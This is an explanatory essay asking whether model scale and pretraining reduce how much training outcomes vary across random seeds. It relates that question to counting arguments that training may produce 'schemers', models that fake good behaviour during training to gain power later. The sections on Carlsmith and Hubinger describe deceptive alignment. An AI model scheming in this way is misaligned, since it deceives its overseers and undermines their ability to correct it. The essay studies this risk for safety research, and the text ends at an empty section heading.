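# Whether scale and pretraining narrow the set of solutions that neural network training can reach

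## The counting argument and the question about scale

Training a neural network is a search for good values of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input. Large language models have billions of weights. The search usually starts from random values. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the target outputs. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard method for doing this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

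This procedure does not guarantee a single end point. Two runs can reach the same low loss with different weights, and the resulting models sometimes behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. This has become part of a dispute in AI safety about deception. Some researchers argue that many possible models would do well in training and that most of these would be deceptive, so training may produce a deceptive one. Much of the evidence that training runs diverge comes from networks far smaller than the ones the dispute is about, so it matters whether greater size or a pretrained starting point narrows the range of results.

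Chance enters a training run through the seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the two that usually matter are the starting weights and the order of the data. The paper trained a language model of 300 million weights several times, varying one or both, and found that either alone produced most of the variation in final loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated its training runs on models of three billion weights with new seeds, each of which changed both the starting weights and the data order and left every other setting alone.

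Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very broad collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains the resulting weights further on something narrower, such as answering questions politely or sorting film reviews. The random seed affects less in fine-tuning, because every run can start from the same pretrained weights. The remaining randomness is mostly in the order of the data and the starting values of any small part that the developer adds for the new task.

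A training run's solution is the network it ends with. Whether two runs reached the same solution depends on whether we compare their weights, their internal representations, or their outputs. Two runs with different seeds almost never end with identical weights, but they may still have similar internal representations or give the same answers on every input that anyone tries.

### Schemers, and two ways of counting them

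*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, gives the fullest statement of the argument about deception. It defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about consequences beyond the "episode", the period over which training actively pushes it to do well. It must also aim for high reward because it expects this to bring power later. A model that flatters its users because flattery earns high ratings is dishonest, but it is a schemer only if the ratings are a means to power.

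Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard methods of the time, and called the number a gut estimate. A good part of it rests on a count of possible goals. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode. Several kinds of model would score well:

- a model that wants gold coins within the episode, which is what the developers had in mind;
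- a model that wants something that nearly always comes along with the coins;
- a model that wants the reward itself;
- a schemer, which might want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, and collects coins now because good scores keep its long-term prospects alive.

The non-schemers on this list need fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it. So the models that do well in training include, in some sense, more schemers than non-schemers, and other things equal, one should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

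Carlsmith grants that training narrows the field to models that get high reward, and the counting argument applies only to those models. A cruder version that counted all possible models would fail. Carlsmith's example is that almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random.

The step from "more" to "probably" is where the two forms of the argument part ways. Carlsmith's *strict counting argument* goes directly from the larger number of schemers to the conclusion that, absent further argument, SGD probably selects one. That step needs the individual models to be equally likely. One could believe that SGD behaves like a uniform draw from all the models that score well, or one could admit ignorance about what SGD favours and spread one's bets evenly for that reason. Either way the schemers, as the larger group, take most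 of the probability. (Strictly one needs a measure here and not a count, since the space of possible goals looks infinite, though any real computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights.)

Carlsmith does not put most weight on this form. SGD might favour one whole class of models over another, in which case the number of models in each class is much weaker evidence about which class it will select. In the analogy, a man named Bob goes out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, the ratio seems to be some evidence about where he will eat. But Bob chooses by cuisine, so if he prefers Mexican food, he may go to a Mexican restaurant however rare they are.

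Carlsmith instead finds the *hazy counting argument* persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid schemers. This argument doesn't use a uniform distribution, but the number of goals that would lead to scheming still matters, because it separates scheming from possibilities that are merely conceivable. For example, a model could also aim at high reward because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that idea much weight, since so few goals lead to it. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both forms, arguing that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks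 memorise their training data and fail on everything else.

### Why differences between seeds look like support

Both forms assume that good performance in training does not determine the model's goal. Proponents have mostly defended this assumption with thought experiments. DeepMind (2022) compared two imaginary systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that pursues some other goal but knows that it will be penalised for showing it. They behave identically in training, so training could produce either. The online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have acquired a taste for bright colours, smooth arm movements, or approving looks from the owner.

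Seeds seem to offer a way to observe such openness in real networks. If two models trained with the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds score equally well on the training task and then disagree on unfamiliar inputs, neither the data nor the rest of the training procedure can have settled how to treat those inputs. This is called underdetermination. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, connected it directly to scheming, citing repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model from Google, that used exactly the same data and sometimes generalised in completely different ways. If chance can decide how a model handles an unfamiliar sentence, it may also decide what goal a more capable model pursues. Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, raised as an open question whether properties like "deceptiveness" and "goal"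 would vary between training runs at a higher level of capability.

Training can consistently reach the same solution even when the data fit more than one. Hubinger's talk gives another example that illustrates this. A network is trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another shape, then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. A colour detector and a shape detector fit the training data equally well, but according to Hubinger the network always sorts by colour, so rerunning the experiment with new seeds would show no disagreement. The outcome is determined by the inductive bias of the training process, meaning whatever apart from the data makes it end in one solution over another.

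Differences between seeds are therefore stronger evidence of underdetermination than the mere existence of alternatives, though they only reveal variation in the properties that somebody measured. Carlsmith separates two questions that writers often treat as one under the heading of "path dependence", the sensitivity of the final model to details of its training. The first is whether a different random start gives an importantly different result. The second is whether it matters that SGD has to build a model step by step rather than all at once. Varying results across seeds bear mainly on the first question, because a process that builds models step by step could still arrive at the same one every time.

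### The argument from scale

Researchers have far more evidence about the effects of random seeds in small models than in large ones, because a second training run costs about as much as the first. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, call training many seeds prohibitively expensive at large scales, so they use toy models and language models with only some of their weights reset. Even at three billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* relied on single runs for its main experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have continued to train larger models. Carlsmith expects the risk of scheming to grow as models become more powerful, so the counting argument mainly concerns models that almost nobody trains twice.

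The argument below is a reason not to fill the gap by assuming that frontier models, the most capable of their day, are as underdetermined as small ones.

1. Toy and mid-size models show many solutions: repeated training on the same data often gives models that differ.
2. Larger models vary less from seed to seed.
3. Models that start from pretrained weights vary less than models that start from random ones.
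4. So frontier training, which involves very large models and fine-tunes them from pretrained weights, is less underdetermined than the results on toy and mid-size models suggest.
5. Counting arguments need training to leave a wide choice of solutions.

Therefore counting arguments lose support.

Some published work supports each of the first three premises. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied widely across eight seeds, which is evidence that premise 1 isn't limited to toy models. For premise 2, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) that larger language models move back towards agreement late in training, while smaller ones never do.

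Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, gives a reason to expect premise 3. A pretrained model already contains many features that could serve the new task, and different combinations of them would fit the fine-tuning data about equally well. But after heavy enough pretraining, one set of features probably stands out as the most predictive, so every fine-tuning run relies on it. This argument depends on how close pretraining came to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. Kirk thought that the largest language models of 2023 were far from that point, because their developers had made only one pass through the data, and inferred that fine-tuning them would give different results from run to run. So someone can accept a version of premise 3 without accepting premise 4.

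A rival claim is that scale widens the set of solutions. A larger network can express a wider range of functions, as Belrose and Pope note while arguing against counting arguments. With suitable weights, a wider network can imitate a narrower one by leaving its extra units idle, and it can also do things that the narrower one cannot. More functions will then fit any given training set, and training might reach a wider range of them. Some solutions do not exist at all below a certain size. Zhao and colleagues confirm that particular algorithms need a minimum capacity, and they find that outcomes across seeds fall into separate clusters, some successful and some not. Scheming presumably also needs a minimum capacity. A model too small to represent its own training, or to plan beyond the current episode, cannot be a schemer whatever its seed, so on the rival claim, growth makes scheming a possible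 solution.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, but each is definite only if it specifies a measure of difference, and one measure can fall without another falling. Premise 4 extrapolates from models that researchers have trained repeatedly to models that they have not. It also has a conceptual part, since it treats variation between seeds as a guide to how much the training process leaves undetermined. The rival claim has both conceptual and empirical parts too. It is close to a mathematical truth that larger networks can express more solutions, but experiments are needed to find out whether training ever reaches the additional ones.

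Premise 5 is conceptual and depends on what "choice" means. It could mean that actual training runs reach many different solutions, or only that many models would fit the data, whichever one training produces. Hubinger's talk relies on the second, weaker meaning. In its "low path dependence" scenario, every run converges on essentially the same solution, and Hubinger still counts the possible models of each kind to estimate which kind that solution is likely to be.

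## Solutions that fit, solutions that can be reached, and solutions that are likely

The two meanings of "choice" correspond to two sets of solutions, the fitting set and the reachable set. How often training reaches each solution also matters, because a procedure that can reach many solutions may still reach the same one nearly every time.

The *fitting set* contains everything a model could express that does well enough on the training data. Machine learning researchers usually call it the Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines it as the models whose training performance comes close to the best available, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses much the same definition:

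fitting set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the set of functions the architecture can express, L is the training loss (plus any penalty for complexity), f* is the member of F with the lowest L, and ε is a small tolerance, typically worth 1 to 3 percent of accuracy. The formula does not depend on the training algorithm. A larger F usually gives a larger fitting set, but if it contains a model with lower loss than the old f*, the threshold becomes stricter and some models that used to qualify drop out. If the old f* already has zero loss, enlarging F can only add members to the fitting set.

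The *reachable set* is the part of the fitting set where a given training procedure can end. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used plain SGD to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Starting from random weights, the network learned every training image and classified about 85 percent of new images correctly. They then trained a network on the same photographs with random labels and used the resulting weights as a different starting point. From there, plain SGD on the correct labels again learned every training image, but accuracy on new images was only 56 percent. Both kinds of solution fit the data, but ordinary random starts lead to only one of them. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights and also trained on altered copies of the images, accuracy on new images was between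 94 and 95 percent from both starts. The reachable set therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including how it picks starting weights.

Taken literally, "can end" excludes very few solutions. Random starting weights could happen to be a bad solution already, and nothing would then move SGD away from it. In practice one needs the *outcome distribution*, the probability of each solution when the seed is random.

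Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated such a distribution by training a network a million times, each time from new random weights. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used 10,000 images and stopped as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. They then identified each trained network by its answers on 100 further images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 images in two classes, and a network of this size could express any of them while still fitting the training data. A few tens of these labellings accounted for 90 percent of the probability.

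### A worked example

In a much smaller case, we can list every function that fits the training data. Suppose each input has two binary features that always match in training. The input (0,0) has the label 0, and (1,1) has the label 1. The data don't determine the labels of the mixed inputs (0,1) and (1,0), so four functions fit.

| Function | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | Probability that training ends here |
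|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy feature one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Copy feature two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 only if both features are 1 (AND) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if either feature is 1 (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fitting set has four members and the reachable set has two. The last column is the outcome distribution, and it is very uneven.

*Spread* is the probability that two runs with independently drawn seeds disagree, averaged over inputs. If a run answers 1 on an input with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0 on the training inputs, where all runs agree, and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on each mixed input. The average over all four inputs is 0.09, so a figure for spread means little unless we know which inputs it was averaged over.

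How often two models disagree also depends on how one draws them. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes a similar measure, the probability that two models from the Rashomon set decide differently on an input. If one drew uniformly from the four functions that fit, this probability would be 0.5 on each mixed input, nearly three times the disagreement between actual runs.

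A language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, so measuring its spread requires a different formula. Fehlauer and colleagues average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, over pairs of seeds. They avoid correlation, which other researchers have used, because it can be low when predictions nearly match and high when they differ. Two untrained models that give every word nearly the same probability make almost identical predictions, but their correlation is near zero because the tiny differences between words are random. Two models that both output plain word frequencies, one more sharply than the other, correlate almost perfectly although their probabilities differ.

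Another summary of the outcome distribution is the *effective number* of solutions, the exponential of its entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of solutions is N when N solutions are equally likely, and 1 when one solution has all the probability. For two solutions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325 and the effective number is about 1.4.

The effective number of solutions can be large while their spread is small, and vice versa. In the digit experiment of Mingard and colleagues, dozens of labellings had substantial probability, but the average run got fewer than 2 of the 100 test images wrong. Each image had only two possible answers, so two runs could disagree on an image only if one of them was wrong about it. On average, two runs therefore disagreed on fewer than 4 images, which is a small spread. By contrast, two equally likely solutions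 that give opposite answers on every image would have an effective number of only 2 but a spread of 0.5.

Suppose a smaller model can use only one feature at a time, so it can compute only the two copying functions. A larger model can combine the features, which adds AND and OR to the fitting set. The table uses invented probabilities to show three possible effects of this added capacity, and a case in which the data change instead.

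| Case | Functions that fit | Functions that training reaches | Spread on mixed inputs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2 | 2 (0.9, 0.1) | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Larger model, and training never finds AND or OR | 4 | 2 (0.9, 0.1) | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Larger model, and training also favours feature one more strongly | 4 | 2 (0.99, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| Larger model, and training sometimes finds AND | 4 | 3 (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.03 | 1.1 |
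| Larger model, with the extra training example (0,1) labelled 0 | 2 | 2 (copy feature one 0.5, AND 0.5) | 0.25 | 2 |

In the second row, added capacity doubles the set of functions that fit, but repeated runs would never reveal this. When training sometimes finds AND, the reachable set also grows, yet two runs agree more often than in the smaller model. The extra training example in the last row rules out half of the functions that fit, but runs now divide evenly between the remaining two, so spread increases.

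A small spread doesn't mean the solution is good. If the developers wanted feature two and every run copied feature one, the spread would be zero and every model would be wrong. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) separate two kinds of failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a structural failure, the training data reward the wrong feature. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. A second training run would probably do the same. In an underspecified failure, the training procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and it returns an arbitrary one. Only this second kind of failure shows up as differences between seeds.

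In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a real version of the two-feature problem with strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could label them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts. The two rules give different labels to a string such as ")(", which has equal counts but is not nested. The researchers trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with 15 combinations of starting weights and data order for each of 18 settings. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

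On the strings where the rules disagree, many models followed one rule or the other, but a third group judged each string by its first symbol. That shortcut misclassifies half of the negative training examples, so these models cannot have been using it on familiar strings. The researchers hypothesize that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on inputs like those in training. Someone listing the candidate solutions in advance would probably have left this one out.

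Depth also affected which solution a model learned. Some models with two or three layers learned nesting, but no one-layer model did. Only one-layer models used the first-symbol shortcut.

### When two solutions count as the same

The worked example compares runs only by their answers. Weights and internal representations need measures of their own.

Comparing weights one by one fails because of a symmetry. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10^3498 such reorderings, or permutations, for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer. Only the seed determines which of these equivalent versions a run produces.

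A more informative test looks at what lies between the two sets of weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and measured how much worse the blends performed. The largest rise is the *loss barrier*. In the form that Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, use, the barrier between weights a and b is

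B(a, b) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λa + (1 − λ)b) − λL(a) − (1 − λ)L(b) ]

The first term is the loss of the blended network. The other two subtract the loss expected from a straight line between the losses of the two originals. If the originals have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Frankle and colleagues used error rates and subtracted the average of the two endpoints. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, prefer the interpolated version because it follows from the definition of a convex, or bowl-shaped, region. The two versions give the same result when the endpoints have the same loss.

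Two networks are *linearly connected* if the barrier between them is near zero. A *basin* is a region of low-loss weights in which straight lines without a barrier join the solutions. Before measuring the barrier, researchers often reorder the units of one network to match the other as closely as they can. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the closest match between the weights is computationally intractable in general for networks of more than two layers, so researchers use approximations. Kwok and colleagues point out that if a barrier remains after matching, either the networks really differ or the search missed a better reordering.

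Pairwise connectivity also does not establish that all the solutions lie in a single basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that for every pair of networks some reordering connects them, from a strong one, that each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others. The paper concludes that the evidence at the time supported only the weak claim. Connectivity also depends on how the solutions were found. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss weights that no reordering could connect, and took this as a sign that SGD is biased towards solutions that do connect. Connectivity therefore describes the reachable set and may not hold for the whole fitting set.

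Representations are the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside a network. Two networks may have different numbers of units, in a different order, so one cannot compare them unit by unit. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing relations between inputs. One feeds the same set of inputs to both networks and records the activity at a chosen layer. For each network, one then tabulates how similar every input's activity is to every other input's. If both networks treat two cat photographs as close together and a truck as far from either, their tables match, whichever units do the work. After centring each table (subtracting its averages), one computes

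CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √( HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y) )

where X and Y are the two sets of activity and HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two tables vary together. The result is 1 for tables that match up to scale and near 0 for unrelated ones. Kwok and colleagues convert it to an angle, so that 0 means identical and a right angle means unrelated, and compute it from 1,000 inputs at the last block of layers.

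Most safety questions are about behaviour. Comparing models' behaviour requires a stated set of inputs, because models that agree on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones, as in the two-feature example. D'Amour and colleagues use what they call stress tests, which may break results down by subgroup, draw inputs from a shifted source, or alter one input in a controlled way and check whether the output changes as it should. They tested systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every application, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed did equally well on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on at least one stress test.

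Identical weights guarantee identical representations and behaviour, but the reverse does not hold. Two networks can have a zero barrier between them or a high CKA score and still compute different functions.

### Path dependence

All these measures compare finished models. Hubinger and Hebbar's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* is also concerned with how models get there. It breaks path dependence into eight questions that might have separate answers:

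- Variance across runs: how much do final models differ when only the seed changes?
- Sensitivity to the setup: would two laboratories with broadly the same method but different implementation details get similar models?
- Distinct clusters: when models differ, do they fall into a few types or lie along a continuum?
- Stability of clusters: does a run settle into one type early and return to it after a small nudge?
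- Predictive power: can one tell from a half-trained model how the final one will turn out?
- Early interventions: how much does a change early in training affect the result?
- Survival of circuits: do the mechanisms that a network learns first persist, or do later ones replace them?
- Closed form: can one tell which of two final models is likelier by inspecting them, for example by asking which is simpler, without following the order in which training built them?

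Spread measures variance across runs, and the question about clusters concerns the shape of the outcome distribution. The last question is whether one could calculate that distribution without simulating training. Mingard and colleagues have some evidence that one can, at least for small networks. They estimated how often each labelling would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. The few tens of labellings that dominated this estimate also dominated the SGD runs. So outcomes can vary somewhat across runs while their distribution follows a rule that does not depend on the order of learning.

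The authors suspected that the eight properties occur together but said they had no proof. A commenter on the post doubted that one answer would hold for all of machine learning, since some training processes are probably path-dependent and others are not. The commenter added that low path dependence is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs.

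An average over training runs can mislead when the runs form separate clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using data that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a crude one based on word order. On test sentences that separate the rules, following the correct rule scores 100 percent and following the crude one scores 0. When 90 percent of the relevant training data favoured the correct rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 percent, so individual models applied the rules inconsistently. Most six-layer models reached 100 percent and some fell to 0, so their average would describe hardly any of them.

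The post ends with an open question about two kinds of consistency. Consistency over time is how well a half-trained model predicts the final one, and consistency between runs is how well one finished run predicts another. If path dependence is a single scale, the two should trade off. At the high end, the effects of early accidents persist, so a run's final model can be predicted from its own half-trained model but not from other runs. At the low end, all runs reach the same solution, possibly after a late change that removes their earlier differences.

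Some results look like the high end of this scale. Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained image networks and finished training each copy with a different data order. When they made the copies at the start of training, the copies of every network except the smallest ended with a barrier between them. When they made the copies after 3 percent of training for one CIFAR-10 network, or about 20 percent for a larger network trained on ImageNet, the copies ended in the same basin. Each run had settled on a basin quite early, though the basin differed from run to run.

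Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that training runs can be inconsistent over time as well as with one another. They used the same question-formation task, with 50 seeds for each mixture of training data. Accuracy on familiar sentences was steady in every run. Accuracy on the test sentences settled in some runs and kept swinging in others, and every run that settled finished at either 0 or 100 percent. When nearly all the supplementary sentences favoured one rule, the runs usually settled on that rule, so they were consistent both over time and with one another. Some more mixed datasets produced runs that swung during training and also ended in different places.

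These models had six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and one of the two studies compared basins while the other compared behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. Still, Qin and colleagues' runs show that the two kinds of consistency need not trade off, so agreement between finished runs is not a reason to think that a half-trained model would have been a poor guide to the final one.

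## How added capacity creates new solutions

A larger network can do everything a smaller one can, at the same training loss. A wider network can compute the same function as a narrower one by leaving its extra units idle. A transformer can also gain layers without changing its function, because each layer adds its output to a running total, and a layer whose output weights are zero adds nothing.

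Enlarging a model cannot shrink the set of solutions whose training loss is below a fixed threshold. The set usually grows, and it can do so quickly. Suppose the training data do not determine the binary labels of ten unfamiliar inputs. A model that can only copy one feature or another may have two ways to label them, while a model flexible enough to label each input independently has 2^10, or 1,024, all of which fit the training data equally well.

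But training might never reach the other 1,022. A stronger case for the rival claim would require solutions that training reaches in larger models but never in smaller ones.

### Solutions with a minimum size

The addition experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found such a solution. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of attention heads in each layer (a head is a component that picks out which earlier parts of the input to use) and, separately, the number of layers. At each size, they trained 200 models with different random seeds until every model converged on the training lengths.

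In the smallest models, no run could handle the longer numbers. At two heads per layer, or at three layers, a group of highly accurate runs suddenly appeared, with a clear gap between them and the runs that still failed. As size increased further, the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. Success became the most common result only at a larger size than where it first appeared, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

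Exact scoring might have exaggerated the gap, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, and the runs still formed two clusters.

They found a similar minimum on a counting task, where models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce 60. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the training lengths but failed at 60 in every run, however wide they were. Adding width did not make up for the lack of depth on this task, so treating capacity as a single quantity is too simple.

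In both tasks the new solution is the one a developer would want. The question-formation task is better evidence for the rival claim, because there the added layers let models learn a bad solution, the crude word-order rule, as well as a good one. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the three-layer models applied the rules inconsistently because they lacked the capacity to learn either one properly. Doubling the depth to six layers made individual models more consistent but increased the differences between runs. Some runs still learned the crude rule even when all the supplementary sentences favoured the correct one.

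A model presumably also needs a minimum size to be able to scheme, and the addition results make it plausible that this minimum could be well below the size at which most training runs produce that ability. But a model that can plan far ahead may not have a goal that makes scheming worthwhile, and the addition experiment doesn't measure how often training would produce such a goal.

### Why spread can rise and then fall

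Suppose that a new solution becomes possible at some size, and that a share p of runs find it while the rest all reach the same older solution. If the two solutions disagree on the inputs we test, the spread on those inputs is 2p(1 − p), by the same formula as in the two-feature example.

| Model size | Share of runs with the new solution, p | p(1 − p) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the minimum | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
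| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |

A researcher who compared the first two sizes would report that scale makes runs differ more, and one who compared the last two would report the opposite. Comparing the first with the last would show no change in how much runs differ, although nearly every run now reaches the new solution. Small samples can also hide the new solution. When p is 0.05, ten runs have about a 60 percent chance of all missing it, and the experimenter would then conclude that it does not exist at that size.

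The spread rises at first only if failing runs count as agreeing with each other, as they do when answers are marked only right or wrong. But a 40-digit sum has many possible wrong answers. If no two failing runs gave the same one, two runs would agree only when both had the new solution. The spread would then be 1 − p², which falls from almost 1 to 0.75 and then to about 0.1. So the same runs can support either side of the dispute, depending on how they are scored.

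Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for the falling half of the curve in real language models. They took two pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained all the weights on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They repeated this 80 times for each model, with different random values each time. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters. In one, the models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required form. In the other, they scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. All of the larger model's runs scored around 25 percent or higher.

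This looks like p rising towards 1, but size was not the only difference between the models, because the larger one made five passes through its data and the smaller one made two. The larger model's runs also split into clusters when the data contained fewer questions, which suggests that extra size reduced the amount of training needed without removing the underlying split between solutions. The overall training loss would not have revealed this split, because its distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

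Larger models do not always succeed more often, either. On the counting task, widening a four-layer model first lowered the share of successful runs and then raised it, even though the successful runs kept getting better as width increased. Comparing only two widths could therefore suggest a rise or a fall, depending on which two were chosen.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed up Zhao and colleagues' results by testing Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training. The tests covered ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, a model sees a string that runs from 1 to 9, then the start of the same string again, and has to supply the final 9. All ten seeds learned to do this by the end of training at both 160 and 410 million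 weights, but some of the smaller models did not. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

The ability appeared suddenly, when several attention heads learned to attend to the right earlier positions. To check that this was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of the most influential heads just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint saved just before the jump, which gave that checkpoint most of the ability.

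On artificial tasks, models with more heads reached a lower loss. The researchers hypothesize that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so more heads mean more chances to find it. If each head had a 10 percent chance and they were independent (real heads are not), at least one of eight heads would find the pattern 57 percent of the time, and at least one of 32 heads would find it 97 percent of the time. Extra capacity would then add attempts at the same solution as well as new solutions, and the added attempts make runs more alike. This mechanism is separate from the averaging that makes very wide networks behave similarly.

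Because the ability appears at a random time, some of the runs that "failed" may have only needed more training. If every run stops at the same step, a difference in speed can look like a difference in solution. Baherwani and colleagues tested basic skills in models with fewer than one billion weights, and they leave open whether more advanced abilities in larger models behave the same way.

### Random changes to pretrained weights

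The experiments so far follow one or two solutions at a time. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried to measure how many good solutions surround a pretrained model. They took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, added a little random noise to every weight, and scored each altered copy on standard tasks. No gradient was involved. They define *solution density* as the probability that an altered copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

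δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight in these measurements. When m is zero, density is the share of altered copies that do at least as well as the original. This share rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Density also rose between these two models for larger margins m, such as an improvement of five percentage points.

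Their measure of diversity, *spectral discordance*, asks whether the same copies do well on everything. They ranked 500 altered copies on each of seven tasks and calculated how strongly the rankings on each pair of tasks correlate:

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks)

D would be 0 if the same copies did best on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task didn't predict its rank on another. D also rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola concluded that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each better than the original at some tasks and worse at others, while such specialists are rare and hard to find around a small model.

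They then used the thicket in a method called RandOpt, which makes up to 5,000 altered copies, tests them on 200 examples, keeps the best 50, and takes a majority vote of their answers. With the same training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, which use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely.

If this picture is right, it is some of the best evidence for the rival claim, because it suggests that larger models have more good solutions close by, and more varied ones. The breadth of the pretraining data also seems to matter a good deal. In a toy version of the experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. After training on several kinds of curve, its altered copies continued a straight line in many different ways, but after training on straight lines alone, nearly all the copies continued it correctly, with little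 variety.

Both measures could also rise because larger models are more robust to noise. Noise may ruin many copies of a small model on every task at once, which lowers density and makes the rankings agree. A more robust model would have fewer ruined copies, so it would score higher on both measures even without any new specialists around it. Robustness can't explain why some copies beat the original by five points, so it explains at most part of the rise in density, but it could explain more of the rise in diversity.

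### How much of the thicket is in the weights

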